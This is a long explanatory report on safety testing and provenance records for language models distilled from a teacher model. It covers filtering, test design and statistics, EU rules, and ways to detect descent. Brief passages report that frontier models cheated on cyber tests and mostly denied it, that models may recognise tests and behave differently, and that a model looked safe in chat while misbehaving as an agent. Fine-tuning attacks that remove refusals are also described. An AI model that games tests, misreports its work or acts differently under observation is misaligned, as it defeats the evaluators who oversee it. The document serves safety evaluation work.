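There is fairly good evidence that a developer can remove a model's factual knowledge of one field and keep its knowledge of related fields. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models to know biology but not medicine, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. An ordinary model would have reached the same performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. When they removed whole documents, that fraction was only about 1/30.

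A student's developer could filter the teacher's answers the same way, keeping a useful explanation of fermentation but not training on the one sentence about a toxin.

Filtering requires someone to label the data correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that tolerates labeling mistakes better. It confines the unwanted subject to certain weights during training, so that the developer can delete those weights afterwards. An owner could train the teacher this way, but would have to choose the unwanted subjects before training.

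I expect dangerous cyber skills to be much harder to separate from useful ones. Someone who can find and fix a flaw in a program can usually also see how to exploit it. A developer can filter out ready-made attack code, but a student that learns to program well will still learn most of what an attacker needs.

### Relearning from public text

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a student helps only if the student can't easily be taught it later. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training could resist. That would deter a casual attacker who downloads a student's weights, though perhaps not a well-funded one.

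If the weights stay on a company's servers, outsiders can't fine-tune them, and the main risk is the developer's own later training. A team that updates its student with recent scientific papers could accidentally restore the missing knowledge, so it would have to apply the same filter to every later dataset.

Search tools are a bigger problem, because the student doesn't need to relearn anything if it can look the answer up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A student with web access therefore also has to refuse dangerous requests. Rathi and Radford's results are reassuring, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. But those models only had to recognise a whole subject, which is easier than recognising a harmless-looking step in a dangerous procedure.

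O'Brien and colleagues also combined filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. The combination helped when the dangerous information was in the prompt, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents.

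## Testing the student before release

Before releasing a student, its developer should give the same prompts to the student, the teacher and the student's base model. All three should run with the same settings and without external safeguards, and the same graders should score their answers. Comparing the student with the teacher shows whether it meets the agreed standard, while comparing it with the base model shows what distillation changed. The attack success rates below are invented.

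| Base | Teacher | Student | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 2% | The student's refusals improved to the teacher's level |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | The student kept refusals it already had |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | Distillation damaged the student's refusals |
| 10% | 2% | 10% | The teacher's refusals did not transfer |

A developer whose student complies with 10% of harmful requests needs the base model's score to tell whether distillation removed refusals the base model already had or failed to add any.

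Further training can also change a model regardless of the teacher, so a copy of the base fine-tuned on harmless data without the teacher is a useful control. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used one with a small Qwen model. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, a copy fine-tuned on correct medical advice refused 79%, and a copy fine-tuned on subtly harmful advice refused 62%. Without the control, the whole 25-point fall would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice, although the 8-point fall after correct advice could be chance, since there were only 35 requests. The same control helps when the base is a plain pre-trained model that doesn't yet answer like an assistant.

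### The version that users get

A model can pass a test in one setting and fail it in another. Kaplan fine-tuned the Qwen model on medical answers, three quarters of them harmful, then asked it questions about taking more resources or power than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning on, it behaved about as well as the control. With reasoning off, it gave the well-behaved answer 30 percentage points less often. It gave harmful medical advice on 2% of questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off. If a developer tests a student only with reasoning on, but lets customers turn it off to save money, the results don't cover the setting those customers use.

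Apple's students have settings of this kind too. The 20-billion-parameter model uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time, and Apple chooses the number for each use. Apple also compresses its models to fit its devices. Each size could refuse differently, so each needs its own test after compression.

### What the test should cover

| Area | Inputs | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmful requests, both direct and disguised | Attack success rate close to the teacher's |
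| Over-refusal | Harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous | Refusal rate close to the teacher's |
| Languages | Both kinds of request in every supported language | Results for each language |
| Long conversations | Fixed conversations and simulated users | Whether refusals weaken over time |
| Tool use | Simulated tasks with working tools | Actions in the logs |
| Honesty | Questions sorted by whether the student knows the answer | Confidence that matches the student's own accuracy |
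| Dangerous capability | Expert tasks, after removing refusals | No more skill than the teacher, and how much more than the base |

An average safety score across languages can hide a larger drop in some of them. The Qwen student that Zhang and colleagues trained on o1-mini's answers became 1.7 points less safe in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, but 6.1 points less safe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The training data contained no Swahili or Javanese. A good test should include languages missing from the training data to check whether the behaviour spreads to them.

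Long conversations are hard to compare because a user's next message depends on the model's last answer. Replaying a fixed conversation gives every model the same input, but the earlier replies in it aren't the student's own. A simulated user is more realistic, but the conversations soon diverge. The developer should use both. Kaplan tried a version of the fixed conversation, placing 100 earlier exchanges full of harmful medical advice before each test question. These exchanges caused little or no change in the Qwen model's behaviour, at least with reasoning on.

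A model that behaves well in chat may still misbehave when it uses tools. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-style prompts made a misaligned model look safe in chat, but it still misbehaved as an agent. Testers also can't rely on a model's own account of its work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked whether five frontier models would cheat in cybersecurity tests. All five did, and most did not admit it when questioned, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

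Before testing for dangerous capabilities, testers should fine-tune a copy of the student to stop refusing, because a refusal can look like ignorance. Comparing this copy with the base model then shows how much dangerous skill the student gained from the teacher.

### How many prompts the test needs

An ordinary statistical test that finds no significant difference between student and teacher may simply have been too small to find one. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem, because the student passes only if the data rule out a difference larger than an agreed margin $\delta$. The number of prompts needed for each model is roughly

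$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\left[p_T(1-p_T) + p_S(1-p_S)\right]}{\left(\delta - (p_S - p_T)\right)^2}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the true attack success rates of teacher and student. The chance of passing a student that is worse by the full margin is $\alpha$, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of passing a student with the assumed rate. Common choices are 2.5% and 90%, which give $z$ values of 1.96 and 1.28.

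If both models comply with 2% of harmful requests, the margin is 1 percentage point, and the samples are independent, the formula gives 10.5 × 0.0392 / 0.0001, or about 4,100 prompts per model. Small changes to these assumptions raise the number sharply.

| Teacher's rate | Student's rate | Margin | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 1 point | 4,100 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.5 points | 16,500 |
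| 2% | 2.5% | 1 point | 18,500 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 point | 18,900 |

A student that is half a point worse than its teacher is within the margin, but its developer would need more than four times as many prompts to show that it is.

Many safety benchmarks have only a few hundred prompts. With 300 prompts, a student exactly as safe as its teacher would have about a 14% chance of passing the test in the first row. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has a 5% chance of no failures in 300 trials, so even a perfect score rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. The usual error bar for a perfect score would have zero width, which is misleading, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. A test with Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. Halving the detectable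 change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a change of 1 point would take roughly 4,300 to 19,000.

Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed, because prompts on which they behave alike add no noise to the difference. In a paired test, the bracket in the formula becomes the share of prompts on which exactly one model complies. If half of each model's failures occur on the same prompts, that share is 2% and the test needs about 2,100 prompts instead of 4,100. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. This factor is $1/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' results. The refusal correlations reported earlier for distilled models ranged from −0.10 to 0.60, so pairing could save nothing or cut the number by a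 factor of 2.5.

Rewordings and translations of one request don't count as separate prompts. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question but treated them as one unit in the statistics. If each request has $m$ versions whose results have a correlation of $r$, $n$ prompts are equivalent to about $n/(1+(m-1)r)$ independent ones. With ten translations and a correlation of 0.3, 3,150 prompts are equivalent to about 850. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives sample-size formulas for non-inferiority tests on grouped data like this.

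Testing each language separately takes even more prompts. Apple lists 25 supported languages. If the results were independent and each test had 90% power, a student exactly as safe as its teacher would pass all 25 tests only 7% of the time. Raising that to 90% would take about 8,300 prompts per language, or more than 200,000 in total. Widening the margin to 3 points for each language would cut the number to about 920 prompts each, and the developer could keep the 1-point margin for all languages combined. But a student could then comply with nearly 5% of harmful requests in one language and still pass.

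A margin also lets safety decline over several generations. If the original teacher complies with 2% of harmful requests, and each new student complies with 1 percentage point more than the model it learned from, the third student will comply with 5%. The contract should therefore also set a fixed ceiling on the compliance rate. A student could comply with at most 11 of 1,000 independent harmful prompts to show with 97.5% confidence that its rate is below 2%.

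### Errors by automated judges

A language model usually scores the answers because there are too many for people to read. Zhang and colleagues' automated judge disagreed with people on 4.6% of a 300-answer sample. When they scored one model's 3,150 answers with a second judge, the share rated unsafe changed by 1.9 percentage points. Both figures exceed a 1-point margin.

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel when it scores a model before and after a change. Suppose the judge catches a share $s$ of unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of safe ones, at the same rates for both models. The measured gap is then

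$$(s-f)(p_S - p_T)$$

The false alarms cancel when one model's rate is subtracted from the other's, but the measured gap is smaller than the true gap. If $s$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.03, a true gap of 1 point is measured as 0.77 points, and the false alarms raise each model's measured rate from 2% to 4.5%. The test would need a smaller margin and about 15,400 prompts to compensate.

The judge's error rate may also differ between the two models. If it wrongly flags 3% of the teacher's safe answers and 4% of the student's, that difference alone uses up the 1-point margin. Kaplan's judge had trouble with replies in which the model misunderstood the question, and a small student may give more of these than its teacher. It is therefore safer to assume that the errors cancel when comparing the student with its base than with its teacher. In the example, the judge would flag about 190 of each model's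 4,100 answers. People could check all of those and a random sample of the rest.

### Reusing the teacher's evidence

The owner's prompts, grading rules and misuse scenarios are worth reusing, provided nobody has trained the student on the test prompts. Evidence that the teacher lacks a dangerous capability is also worth reusing, under the condition given earlier. The teacher's refusal scores can't replace a test of the student, and they are an imprecise benchmark. Kaplan's measurements of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the tester should run the teacher again alongside the student instead of copying a number from the teacher's model card.

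The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has a formal rule for relying on another model's evidence. It classes a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if the model meets the conditions described earlier. The developer must make this comparison separately for each major type of risk, and allow a wider safety margin when it lacks information about the reference model.

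The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the rules, also sets out what makes a reference model safe. The model's developer must have completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office. Models on the market before the code came out in July 2025 can qualify without these steps. In either case, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the risks unacceptable.

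These comparisons apply to a single version of each model. If Apple's teacher was a version of Gemini that Google never released, it might have no such report, in which case it couldn't serve as the reference even if a public version could.

The chapter never mentions distillation, and a student gets no credit for coming from a tested teacher. Earlier wording suggested that it could. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) referred to "safe originator models", and Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to that draft, praised it for avoiding duplicated work on derived models. METR, which evaluates AI models, included a section called "Safely derived models" in its template for company safety policies, but renamed it "Similarly safe or safer models" after the final text appeared (METR, 2025). The final rule suits distillation better, since a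 student can lose its teacher's refusals.

Under the final rule, the developer of a qualifying model does not need to have it tested by independent external evaluators, give outside researchers access after release, write six-monthly reports or publish a summary. The developer must still do its own full assessment before release. The code lets developers avoid repeating "the model's previous systemic risk assessments", which most naturally means assessments of the student itself, but a recital is worded more loosely, so a developer could argue that the teacher's assessments count too. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the exemption as broader. The speaker says that a developer who had shown Anthropic's largest model, Opus, to be safe and used similar protections on the smaller Sonnet and Haiku would have "very few specific things to do"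 for those two.

If the reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. A serious incident involving the teacher could require an earlier update to the student's risk report. These rules won't apply to most students, because the European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

### Models that notice tests

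Every result so far depends on the student behaving the same way in tests and in ordinary use. Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour, though. Kaplan also cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did.

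Testers often look for such remarks in a model's written reasoning, but this may become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

The tester can check for the effect by comparing behaviour on prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary use. Kaplan had two models rate how test-like each question seemed and found no less change on the most test-like questions than on the others. This is reassuring for that experiment, but all the questions were recognisably test-like, so rewritten versions of real users' requests would make a better comparison. A tester with access to a model's weights could also try a method by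 Hua and colleagues, who adjusted a model's activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

Larger models are better at recognising tests, according to work by Chaudhary and colleagues that Kaplan cites, so a small student may recognise fewer tests than its teacher. If the teacher refuses more only because it has recognised the test, it sets an unfairly high standard for the student, which is inconvenient but safe. The greater danger, as with the teacher described earlier, is that the student itself recognises tests.

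### Looking inside the student

Measuring a student's activations can reveal a change that doesn't appear in its answers. Kaplan used a method by Nghiem and colleagues that links particular traits to directions in a model's activations. As the share of harmful medical advice in the training data rose, the Qwen model's activations moved steadily along these directions, though its answers showed no detectable change when reasoning was on.

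Testers would naturally compare a student's activations with those of its own base model, since the two models have the same architecture and the teacher's activations may not correspond to theirs. They still have to decide how much change is too much, because a student that has learned better refusals should also have changed internally. Finding no problem in the activations doesn't prove that there is none. Some of the unlearned models described earlier showed no trace of the forgotten facts in their activations but relearned them quickly. Internal checks are best used to choose where to test behaviour more thoroughly. In Kaplan's experiment, switching off reasoning revealed the same change without any access to activations.

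### Students that others will fine-tune

If the developer publishes the student's weights, other people can modify the model. Samwald and colleagues ask for protections that withstand pressure such as "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking", taking into account how the developer will distribute the model. The release test should therefore include fine-tuned copies of the student.

Testers should train some copies of the student as ordinary customers would, on harmless data such as customer service or medical questions, because that alone can weaken refusals. They should train other copies as an attacker would, to remove the refusals or teach the student a dangerous skill. They should state how much data and compute the imagined attacker has, try several training settings, and judge the student by the attacker's best result.

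The base model gets the same fine-tuning. If its weights are already public and it becomes as dangerous as the student, publishing the student adds little risk. If the student becomes much more dangerous, it has probably learned something useful to an attacker from the teacher's outputs. An attacker with the weights can usually remove refusals, so the decision to publish the weights should depend mainly on what the student can do without refusals.

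### Who should run the tests

The student's developer knows the product best but wants to release it. The teacher's owner has the best prompts and graders, but it may earn fees from the student or compete with it. An owner that competes with the student could use a strict test to delay the release.

The EU's code defines an independent external evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A company that owns the teacher and collects licence fees from the student's developer would struggle to meet that definition. Under the code, outside testers should get adequate access, including, where appropriate, activations, logits and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. But a developer can go without outside testers if it searches early and finds no qualified ones.

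A sensible arrangement would have the owner supply the prompts and keep some secret from the student's developer, while an independent tester runs all the models and sees every answer. The tester needs unfiltered access to both the teacher and the student, which the licence has to grant. The code also bars the developer from storing or analysing inputs and outputs from the outside tests without permission, which helps prevent the developer from training the next student to pass those tests.

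Tests of dangerous capabilities need strong security as well as independence. In one of UK AISI's own cyber tests, AI agents used internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of the work. Few small evaluation firms could afford similar security.

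### When to test again

Updating the teacher doesn't change a finished student, so the developer needs to retest the student only after training it on the new version's outputs. But if someone finds a fault in the old teacher, the developer should check the student for the same fault and related ones, even if the student's weights haven't changed. This is another reason for the contract to require the teacher's owner to report faults.

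Changes to the student itself need a new test more often. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training, new tools and more computing power per answer among the grounds for updating a model's risk report. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. Kaplan's results suggest that settings such as the system prompt and the reasoning limit can matter a great deal, even if a new prompt or a shorter limit looks like a minor change.

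After a small update, the developer can run a shorter paired test against the previous version, then repeat the full test with 4,100 new prompts if the scores differ. The developer should also test the unchanged version twice to see how much the scores vary by chance. Companies that use a student through an online service should repeat their own tests regularly, because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

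## Provenance records and how to check them

Several of the earlier checks depend on facts that nobody can determine from a student's weights, such as which version of the teacher generated the training data. Sequoia Capital notes that weights don't reveal what data a developer used or filtered out. A provenance record supplies these facts. The sample entries below are for Wren, a phone assistant distilled from a teacher called Heron, both of which are fictional.

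| Item | Question it answers | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher version and safety report | Which test results and later fault reports apply? | Heron 4, version of 3 March; safety report of 20 March, filters off |
| Permission | Did the owner allow this training? | Contract of 9 January: text and token probabilities, for a phone assistant only |
| Base model and ancestry | What did the student already know, and does it share a base with the teacher? | Wren Base, 3 billion parameters, trained from random weights; no ancestor in common with Heron |
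| Prompts | What did the developer ask the teacher? | 2 million, including 60,000 harmful ones; an auditor holds the list |
| Teacher's outputs | What could the student learn from? | One answer per prompt, with 12 sampled tokens at each position |
| Filters | What did the developer remove? | 31,000 answers about pathogens and malware; no refusals |
| Training settings | Could someone repeat the run? | Forward KL, temperature 1, two passes; code version and random seeds |
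| Test results | Does this version meet the threshold? | Complied with 74 of 4,100 harmful requests; Heron with 70 |
| Later changes | Has anyone tested the version now in use? | 2 June: compressed to 4 bits and retested. 14 July: new system prompt, not yet retested |

If Heron's owner discovers in August that the March version deletes files too readily, Wren's developer can see at once that it has to check Wren for the same fault.

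The record has to be updated after release because safety test results can arrive later. When Thinking Machines launched a new model in November 2026, outside safety testing was still under way, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). The company at first offered the model only on its own platform and planned to publish the weights when the testing was complete.

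### Making a record tamper-evident

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing a single weight changes the number, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a second file with the same number. A record that includes the hash of Wren's weights therefore identifies that exact file.

Hashes also work for long lists. The developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each of Wren's 2 million prompts, then hashing the results together in pairs until one hash remains. To prove later that a particular prompt was on the list, the developer shows that prompt and 21 intermediate hashes, without revealing any other prompt.

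Anyone who alters a file can also compute a new hash, so the record needs a digital signature too. The developer signs the record with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. The tool can also add the signature to a public log that nobody can change without being noticed, which makes the signature hard to backdate.

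A signature on the finished file doesn't show how the developer made it. For ordinary software, the SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework addresses this with attestations, which record the inputs and instructions that produced an output. At level 1, the attestation only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted build service has to sign it. At level 3, the service must also keep the signing key out of reach of the code it is running, so that a developer can't forge the attestation from inside the build.

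In a distillation run, the output would be the student's weights, and the inputs would be the base model, the teacher's answers and the training code. Software can be usefully checked by building the same program independently and comparing the results bit for bit. This check works poorly for training because two runs often don't match, as processors may add numbers in different orders and round them differently.

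A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began with ordinary software and now also cover models and datasets. A company with thousands of models could search these files for every student of a faulty teacher, but only if each student's file names its teacher, and a file can be valid without that information.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
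|---|---|---|
| Hash | This is the file in the record | Who wrote the record |
| Signature | The holder of this key approved this exact record | Whether the record is true or complete |
| Public log | The signature existed by this date | Anything that happened earlier |
| Build attestation | According to the build service, this code ran on these inputs | Where the inputs came from |
| Bill of materials | The developer declared these components | Components it didn't declare |

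Suppose Wren's developer also trained on 300,000 answers that it took from another company's model through fraudulent accounts, and left them out of the record. Every hash would still match and every signature would still be valid. A record can also be accurate but nearly empty. A signature on NVIDIA's page for Thinking Machines' Inkling model would prove only that NVIDIA wrote the page, which lists the sizes of the text, image, audio and video training data as "Undisclosed".

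Sanctioned distillation makes some omissions easier to catch, because the teacher's owner has its own log. If the owner signs each batch of answers it delivers, and its log shows 2.3 million answers while Wren's record lists 2 million, the developer has to explain the difference. The owner's log can't reveal a second teacher owned by someone else.

### Testing for a shared ancestor

An outsider can test some claims in a record without the developer's help. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that a fine-tuned model usually still behaves much like its parent. They give both models the same $T$ random sentence openings, chosen so that the next word isn't obvious, and measure how often the next token is the same:

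$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_j) = g(x_j)\right]$$

where $f$ is the suspected parent and $g$ the suspected child. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so they measure the child's agreement with several unrelated control models too. They report descent only if the suspected parent beats every control by a statistically significant margin. If Wren agreed with a suspected parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 48%, the gap would be roughly six standard errors, far too large to be chance.

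The test needs only ordinary query access and one token per prompt. On more than 600 public models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, it found 80–90% of the real parent-child pairs, and 90–95% of the pairs it reported were real.

That second figure would be lower where real descendants are rare. Suppose a company checks 1,000 models, 20 of which descend from a faulty base, using a test that finds 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will find 17 descendants and flag about 10 other models by mistake, so only 63% of the models it flags will be descendants. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy fine-tuning can hide descent, and that similar training data can make unrelated models look related. They didn't evaluate the test against developers who deliberately disguise their model's outputs.

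A model can have several ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, compare the target model with a pool of candidates and test whether the closest one is closer than chance would explain. If so, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest. With two real ancestors among 50 candidates, the list included both in 96% of cases and averaged 2.1 models.

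Qiu and colleagues prove that the list will include every ancestor at a chosen confidence level, but only as the number of prompts approaches infinity. The test also treats unrelated candidates as equally distant from the target. If one of them had been trained on data similar to the target's, the test would find it significantly closer given enough prompts and add it to the list. The researchers had too few examples to test models with three ancestors.

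These methods are designed to detect fine-tuning and other light changes to an existing model. They can help confirm the base model listed in a record, and therefore whether the student and teacher share one. Sharing a base model affects the risk of hidden traits. The methods weren't designed to identify a teacher when the student was trained on its text but has a different base model.

### Detecting the teacher

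*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tries to identify the teacher by comparing the student's answers with those of four candidate teachers. It uses the student's base model as a reference so that similarities from before the distillation don't count. The tester doesn't need the original training prompts but does need to know the base model, so a false entry for the base could also make the test for the teacher unreliable. The test is of little use if the real teacher isn't one of the four candidates.

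*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes another method, which needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data. It suits students whose weights are published better than those that run only on a company's servers.

The teacher's owner can make detection easier by watermarking the teacher's text. In a typical scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which next tokens the teacher slightly favours. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and find more of them than chance would produce. A student trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference, much as students can pick up hidden traits.

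*Watermark Basins* (2026) tests students for such a preference without access to their weights. In one experiment, the researchers distilled copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from four watermarked teachers with 8 to 120 billion. At a significance level of 0.05, the test caught 96 to 100% of each teacher's students. But at that level, even a well-calibrated test will flag about one in 20 models that were not distilled from the teacher. A company would want a stricter threshold before accusing anyone, and would then catch fewer students. The tester also has to rebuild the reference data for each teacher and each watermarking scheme.

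The researchers also tested broadly, distilling 1,200 students across 24 architectures for each watermark setting, but these students learned to solve school mathematics problems. A commercial student may train on the teacher's text mixed with much other data and then go through long reinforcement learning, which could weaken the signal.

Watermarks can make the teacher's text worse, since they sometimes favour a less suitable word. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, reduce this effect by using a stand-in student to find which tokens would leave the most detectable trace after training. They report stronger detection for a given loss of quality in mathematics, dialogue and programming, even when they don't know the student's architecture.

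A watermark added while the teacher generates text protects closed models better than open ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher on their own computers controls how tokens are sampled and can leave the watermark out. Token probabilities supplied under a licence won't contain the watermark either, unless the owner alters them too.

### Proving the training run

A developer can also offer evidence about the training itself. It saves the student's weights at regular intervals and publishes hashes of the weights, data and settings for each interval. An auditor then reruns some randomly chosen intervals and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

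Suppose Wren's run has 1,000 intervals and the developer falsified 50 of them. An auditor who reruns 60 has about a 95% chance of choosing at least one false interval, using about 6% of the original training compute. If only one interval is false, the chance falls to 6%, so this check is much better at catching widespread fraud than a small amount of undeclared data. The auditor must also allow for rounding differences, which leaves some room for cheating. To rerun an interval of on-policy distillation, the teacher has to score the student's text again unless the developer saved all the teacher's scores.

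Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the weights or data. Generating these proofs takes far more computation than the training they cover, which makes them impractical for a large student model.

Neither approach proves who wrote the data. The auditor can confirm that Wren trained on a certain file of answers, but needs the owner's signature to know that Heron wrote them.

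### Inkling's chain of teachers

Inkling shows how quickly a chain of models grows, even when the developer trains from scratch:

1. Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training an earlier model, Kimi K2, on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot doesn't specify which Kimi model, if any, learned from Claude.
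2. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned it on text written by open-weight models "including Kimi K2.5". Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling*, the launch announcement, puts this step at a small fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks, took up most of the post-training.
3. The company used Inkling as the teacher for part of the post-training of a smaller model, the preview version of Inkling-Small, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) explains. This was on-policy distillation. Two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks produced the released version.
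4. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) suggests that developers use Inkling as a teacher for their own small models. It recommends a method that matches token probabilities even when the two models have different vocabularies.

The announcements are fairly open about this, but the formal documents aren't. The "Data provenance" entry in Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions public, third-party and synthetic data but not Kimi. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) repeats this wording and doesn't mention that Inkling was the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* covers the company's general practices, not any particular model. In the blog post *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest in it". A customer whose software read only the model cards would conclude that neither model had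 a named teacher.

The record needs safety results for each version, as published scores show. On the harmful requests in FORTRESS, a benchmark about weapons and violence, Kimi K2.5 scored 54.1% and Inkling scored 78.0% (higher is safer), so Kimi's safety results would have been a poor guide to Inkling's.

The preview of Inkling-Small scored 75.6% on harmful requests, and the released version scored 71.6%. The score on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose from 94.1% to 96.9%. The model apparently became more willing to answer both kinds of request during two weeks of training on code, though some of the change could be chance. Anyone who relied on the preview's results would have thought the released model was slightly safer than it was.

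### How far back a record should go

A developer can detect a student's bad behavior on ordinary requests by testing the student, wherever in the chain of models the fault began. The student's ancestry matters for questions that tests can't settle, such as whether each owner gave permission, whether two models share a base, and whether someone has since found a hidden trigger in a distant ancestor.

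A record should trace the weights back to their random initialization. Hidden traits pass most easily along this chain of weights, which is usually short. Inkling's has one link, while Kimi K2.5's goes through Kimi K2.

The record should list every teacher model, meaning any model whose output the developer deliberately generated or bought for training, along with the hash of that model's own record. Each developer then only has to document its own step, and a reader can follow the hashes back to earlier records. In Interconnects' example of the PDF converter, the final model's record would list the converter, and the converter's record would list GPT.

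This rule can't cover AI-written text that a developer happens to collect from the web. Nobody could trace every chatbot that contributed to Inkling's 45 trillion tokens. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* warns that most leading models may already have been distilled from each other. The record can give the dates when the developer collected its web data, which narrows down the models that could have written some of it.

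The record also needs to distinguish "none" from "unknown", because a blank field could mean either that the developer checked and found no teachers or that it never checked. An entry for Inkling might read "Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models, not named; Kimi K2.5's own teachers unknown."

### Privacy, secrecy and small developers

Full public records would expose people as well as companies. Training prompts may come from real conversations, and hashing a prompt doesn't always hide it. Someone who suspects that a patient's diagnosis is in the data can hash the likely sentence and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each prompt before hashing it. If the patient asks for deletion, the developer can erase the prompt and the number, which leaves a hash that nobody can connect to the patient.

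Companies also have good commercial reasons to hide their prompts and filters, which took money and skill to develop. Publishing the owner's harmful test requests could be dangerous too. An auditor can hold this material while the public record contains only its hashes. Companies have much less reason to keep the names of the teacher and the base model secret. Thinking Machines named Kimi K2.5 in its own launch announcement, so putting the name in the model card would have revealed nothing new.

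Hashing and signing should be a minor burden for small developers. Inkling's full weights take up almost 2 terabytes, which a computer that hashes 1 gigabyte per second could process in just over half an hour. A university team that distils a small model from an open teacher could produce most of its record automatically from its training files. Rerunning part of the training costs much more and makes sense mainly for large commercial student models.

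A small team would find a complete ancestry the hardest requirement to meet, because it can't make Moonshot disclose Kimi's teachers. A strict ancestry rule could also effectively ban Chinese open-weight models in the United States, a concern raised in Interconnects. Accepting "unknown" as an answer would avoid this, but that answer should have consequences. A student with an unknown teacher could be sold after broader testing, though a hospital or a defence ministry might reasonably insist on a complete record.

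## Precedents in software and biotechnology licensing

A provenance record shows what a student's developer did, but only a contract or a law can make the developer do it. Software and drug companies have decades of experience with licences that require the buyer to meet a standard. Some of these conditions worked, while others failed because nobody would enforce them or because the owner used them to protect its own business.

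| What the owner licensed | Main condition | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Sun's Java software | Pass Sun's compatibility tests | The licensee, using Sun's test kit |
| Copyleft software | Release derived programs under the same licence | Copyright holders and volunteers |
| AI models under responsible-AI licences | Avoid listed uses and pass on the same bans | Usually nobody |
| Stanford's gene-cloning patents | Try to follow federal safety guidelines | The federal agency declined to |
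| Patented medicines, through the Medicines Patent Pool | Sell only products that recognised regulators have approved | Regulators, plus the pool's auditors |

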